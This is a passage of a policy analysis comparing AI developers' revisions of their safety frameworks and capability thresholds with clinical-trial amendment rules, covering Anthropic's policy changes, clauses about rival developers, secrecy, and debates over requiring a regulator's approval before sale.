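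The reply is only partly successful, because one drug's results are a poor guide to how an unrelated drug will do, whereas successive AI models are closely related. If a company's last three models scored 40, 44 and 48 on a test, its staff can guess that the next will pass 50. Raising the threshold to 55 before training that model is better than raising it afterwards, since the forecast may be wrong, but the company still knows which way the change is likely to help it. Medicine's rule about timing is therefore a weaker safeguard for AI thresholds, and the reasons for a change have to count for more.

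### A dozen developers

Auditors of clinical trials can calculate rates from thousands of cases, but METR found only twelve companies with safety frameworks. By the count in the earlier table, five or six of Anthropic's eight revisions at least partly loosened its framework. That count covers one company over three years, so it can't be treated as a rate for the industry.

The revisions are not independent either. Anthropic changed the same definition of its AI research threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.4. GovAI says that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and worries that they will use its 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. If they do, one company's decision could appear in the count several times.

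There are so few AI revisions that checking each one is practical, but each error also matters more. If COMPare had miscoded one of its 67 trials, its overall findings would barely have changed, whereas an auditor who misreads one AI revision has wrongly accused a named company.

### Whether amendment procedures are too slow

Developers can fairly say that their understanding of AI risks changes faster than a regulator could review it. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. The European Union takes about 49 days to review a substantial change to a clinical trial. At that pace, Anthropic would have issued each new version before a regulator had finished reviewing the previous one.

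However, some of those quick changes corrected recently written text. Version 3.1 resolved an ambiguity that Anthropic says readers noticed after it released version 3.0. An outside reviewer might have found the ambiguity before the release, and a company that had to wait seven weeks for each approval would probably draft more carefully and combine its changes.

The approval rule sketched in the previous section would work in most urgent cases, because new knowledge of a danger usually calls for more protection, and developers could tighten a threshold without waiting for approval. There could be exceptions, such as a safeguard that stops hospitals from using a model to repair their systems during a cyberattack. A narrow clause, based on medicine's exception for urgent safety changes, could let the developer relax the safeguard at once and report the change within seven days.

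### Secrets that would help attackers

Some secrecy about AI capability thresholds is reasonable, because a developer that published its full test of whether a model can help with biological weapons might give attackers a list of the steps that matter most. Secrecy about a trial's outcome measures is rarely reasonable, since publishing one such as "systolic pressure at week 12" puts nobody in danger.

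Drug companies send regulators much that the public never sees, so outsiders can still check information that is kept confidential. Anthropic's policy has a private version of this arrangement. The company may redact its risk reports to protect public safety, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full text. When the policy requires an outside review, the reviewers see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing, and they publish an opinion on whether the redactions were justified.

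The US government has gone further towards secrecy. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, set up a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Publishing the tests could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass. But if the agency later changed the threshold, the public would have no earlier version to compare it with.

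The dangerous details are mostly in the test tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their thresholds in words, so they evidently think the general wording is safe to share. A developer or an agency could keep the tasks secret and still publish the date of each change, its direction, and whether the people who made it had seen a current model's scores.

### When a rival is less careful

AI developers cite their rivals to justify changing their commitments, but a trial sponsor could not defend a switched outcome by saying that another company runs worse trials. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.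 Since version 3.0, Anthropic's promises have been weaker by default and become stronger if rivals are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also has a clause on rivals, which drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

The developers' case looks better when a capability threshold is compared to a trial's stopping boundary. A committee that sees 12 deaths among patients on a drug has to check how many died in the control group, because those patients received the care that everyone would otherwise have had. Developers make a similar comparison when they discuss marginal risk, the danger their model adds beyond what other models already pose. Outside events can matter in trials too. The committee in the premature-birth trial reviews evidence from other studies and can advise on changes to the protocol, including its outcomes.

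Marginal risk can be large even when a rival is careless. Suppose attackers try two models whose safeguards work independently. The rival's safeguards stop 50% of attackers and the second developer's safeguards stop 90%, so 55% of attackers get help from at least one model. If the second developer relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 60%, it is still more protective than the rival, but 70% of attackers now get help. OpenAI's other condition, that a change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, ought to rule this out.

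Rival AI developers may also react to what a company does, whereas a trial's control group does not react to what the sponsor does. If a company loosens its rules and cites a competitor, the next company can cite that company in turn. Requiring every developer to stay more protective than the one it cites would prevent two developers from repeatedly lowering each other's protections, but a single careless firm could still lead all the others to lower theirs to just above its own level.

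Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. To revise the policy, it needs only the board's approval, after consulting the trust. On paper, the company can therefore loosen a threshold more easily than it can justify crossing one by citing a rival.

### The power to refuse

A company cannot sell a new drug without a regulator's approval. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's strength depends on this control over entry to the market, and that AI has no equivalent. A drug sponsor that changes an outcome for a bad reason may lose its approval, but an AI developer that loosens a threshold usually risks much less.

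Researchers disagree about whether AI developers, like drug companies, should need a regulator's approval before selling a product. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts, recommended requiring developers to show that foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products depend, are safe before selling them. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach suits particular applications better, because a regulator may be unable to list in advance all the harms a general model could do. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends that governments seriously consider requiring approval but lay the groundwork first. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) opposes any such requirement.

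A licence would settle less about changing standards than either side suggests. If the harms are as hard to list as the AI Now Institute believes, a regulator would also have to revise its thresholds often, and would need rules for doing so. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warns that regulators in new fields rely on industry for expertise. The people explaining to the regulator why a threshold was too strict might then work for the company that had just crossed it. Under a licence, though, a developer would have to persuade somebody else to agree to a looser standard before acting on it.

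The lack of a licence may also be temporary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale only after a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

The American government has already shown that it can block a model without a licensing law. Its June order states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing, and offers developers a voluntary scheme that gives officials access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping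 US Order*), and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. On June 30, the company announced that the department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed but thinks this episode was worse. An established regulator has to tie its decisions to specific risks, and a process set up by Congress would require published reasons and a chance to appeal. The institute complains that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Fable came back with stricter safeguards, but outsiders could not tell whether the government's standard had changed along with the product, because no standard had been published. By contrast, Amarin had the original terms in writing when FDA withdrew its agreement on icosapent ethyl.
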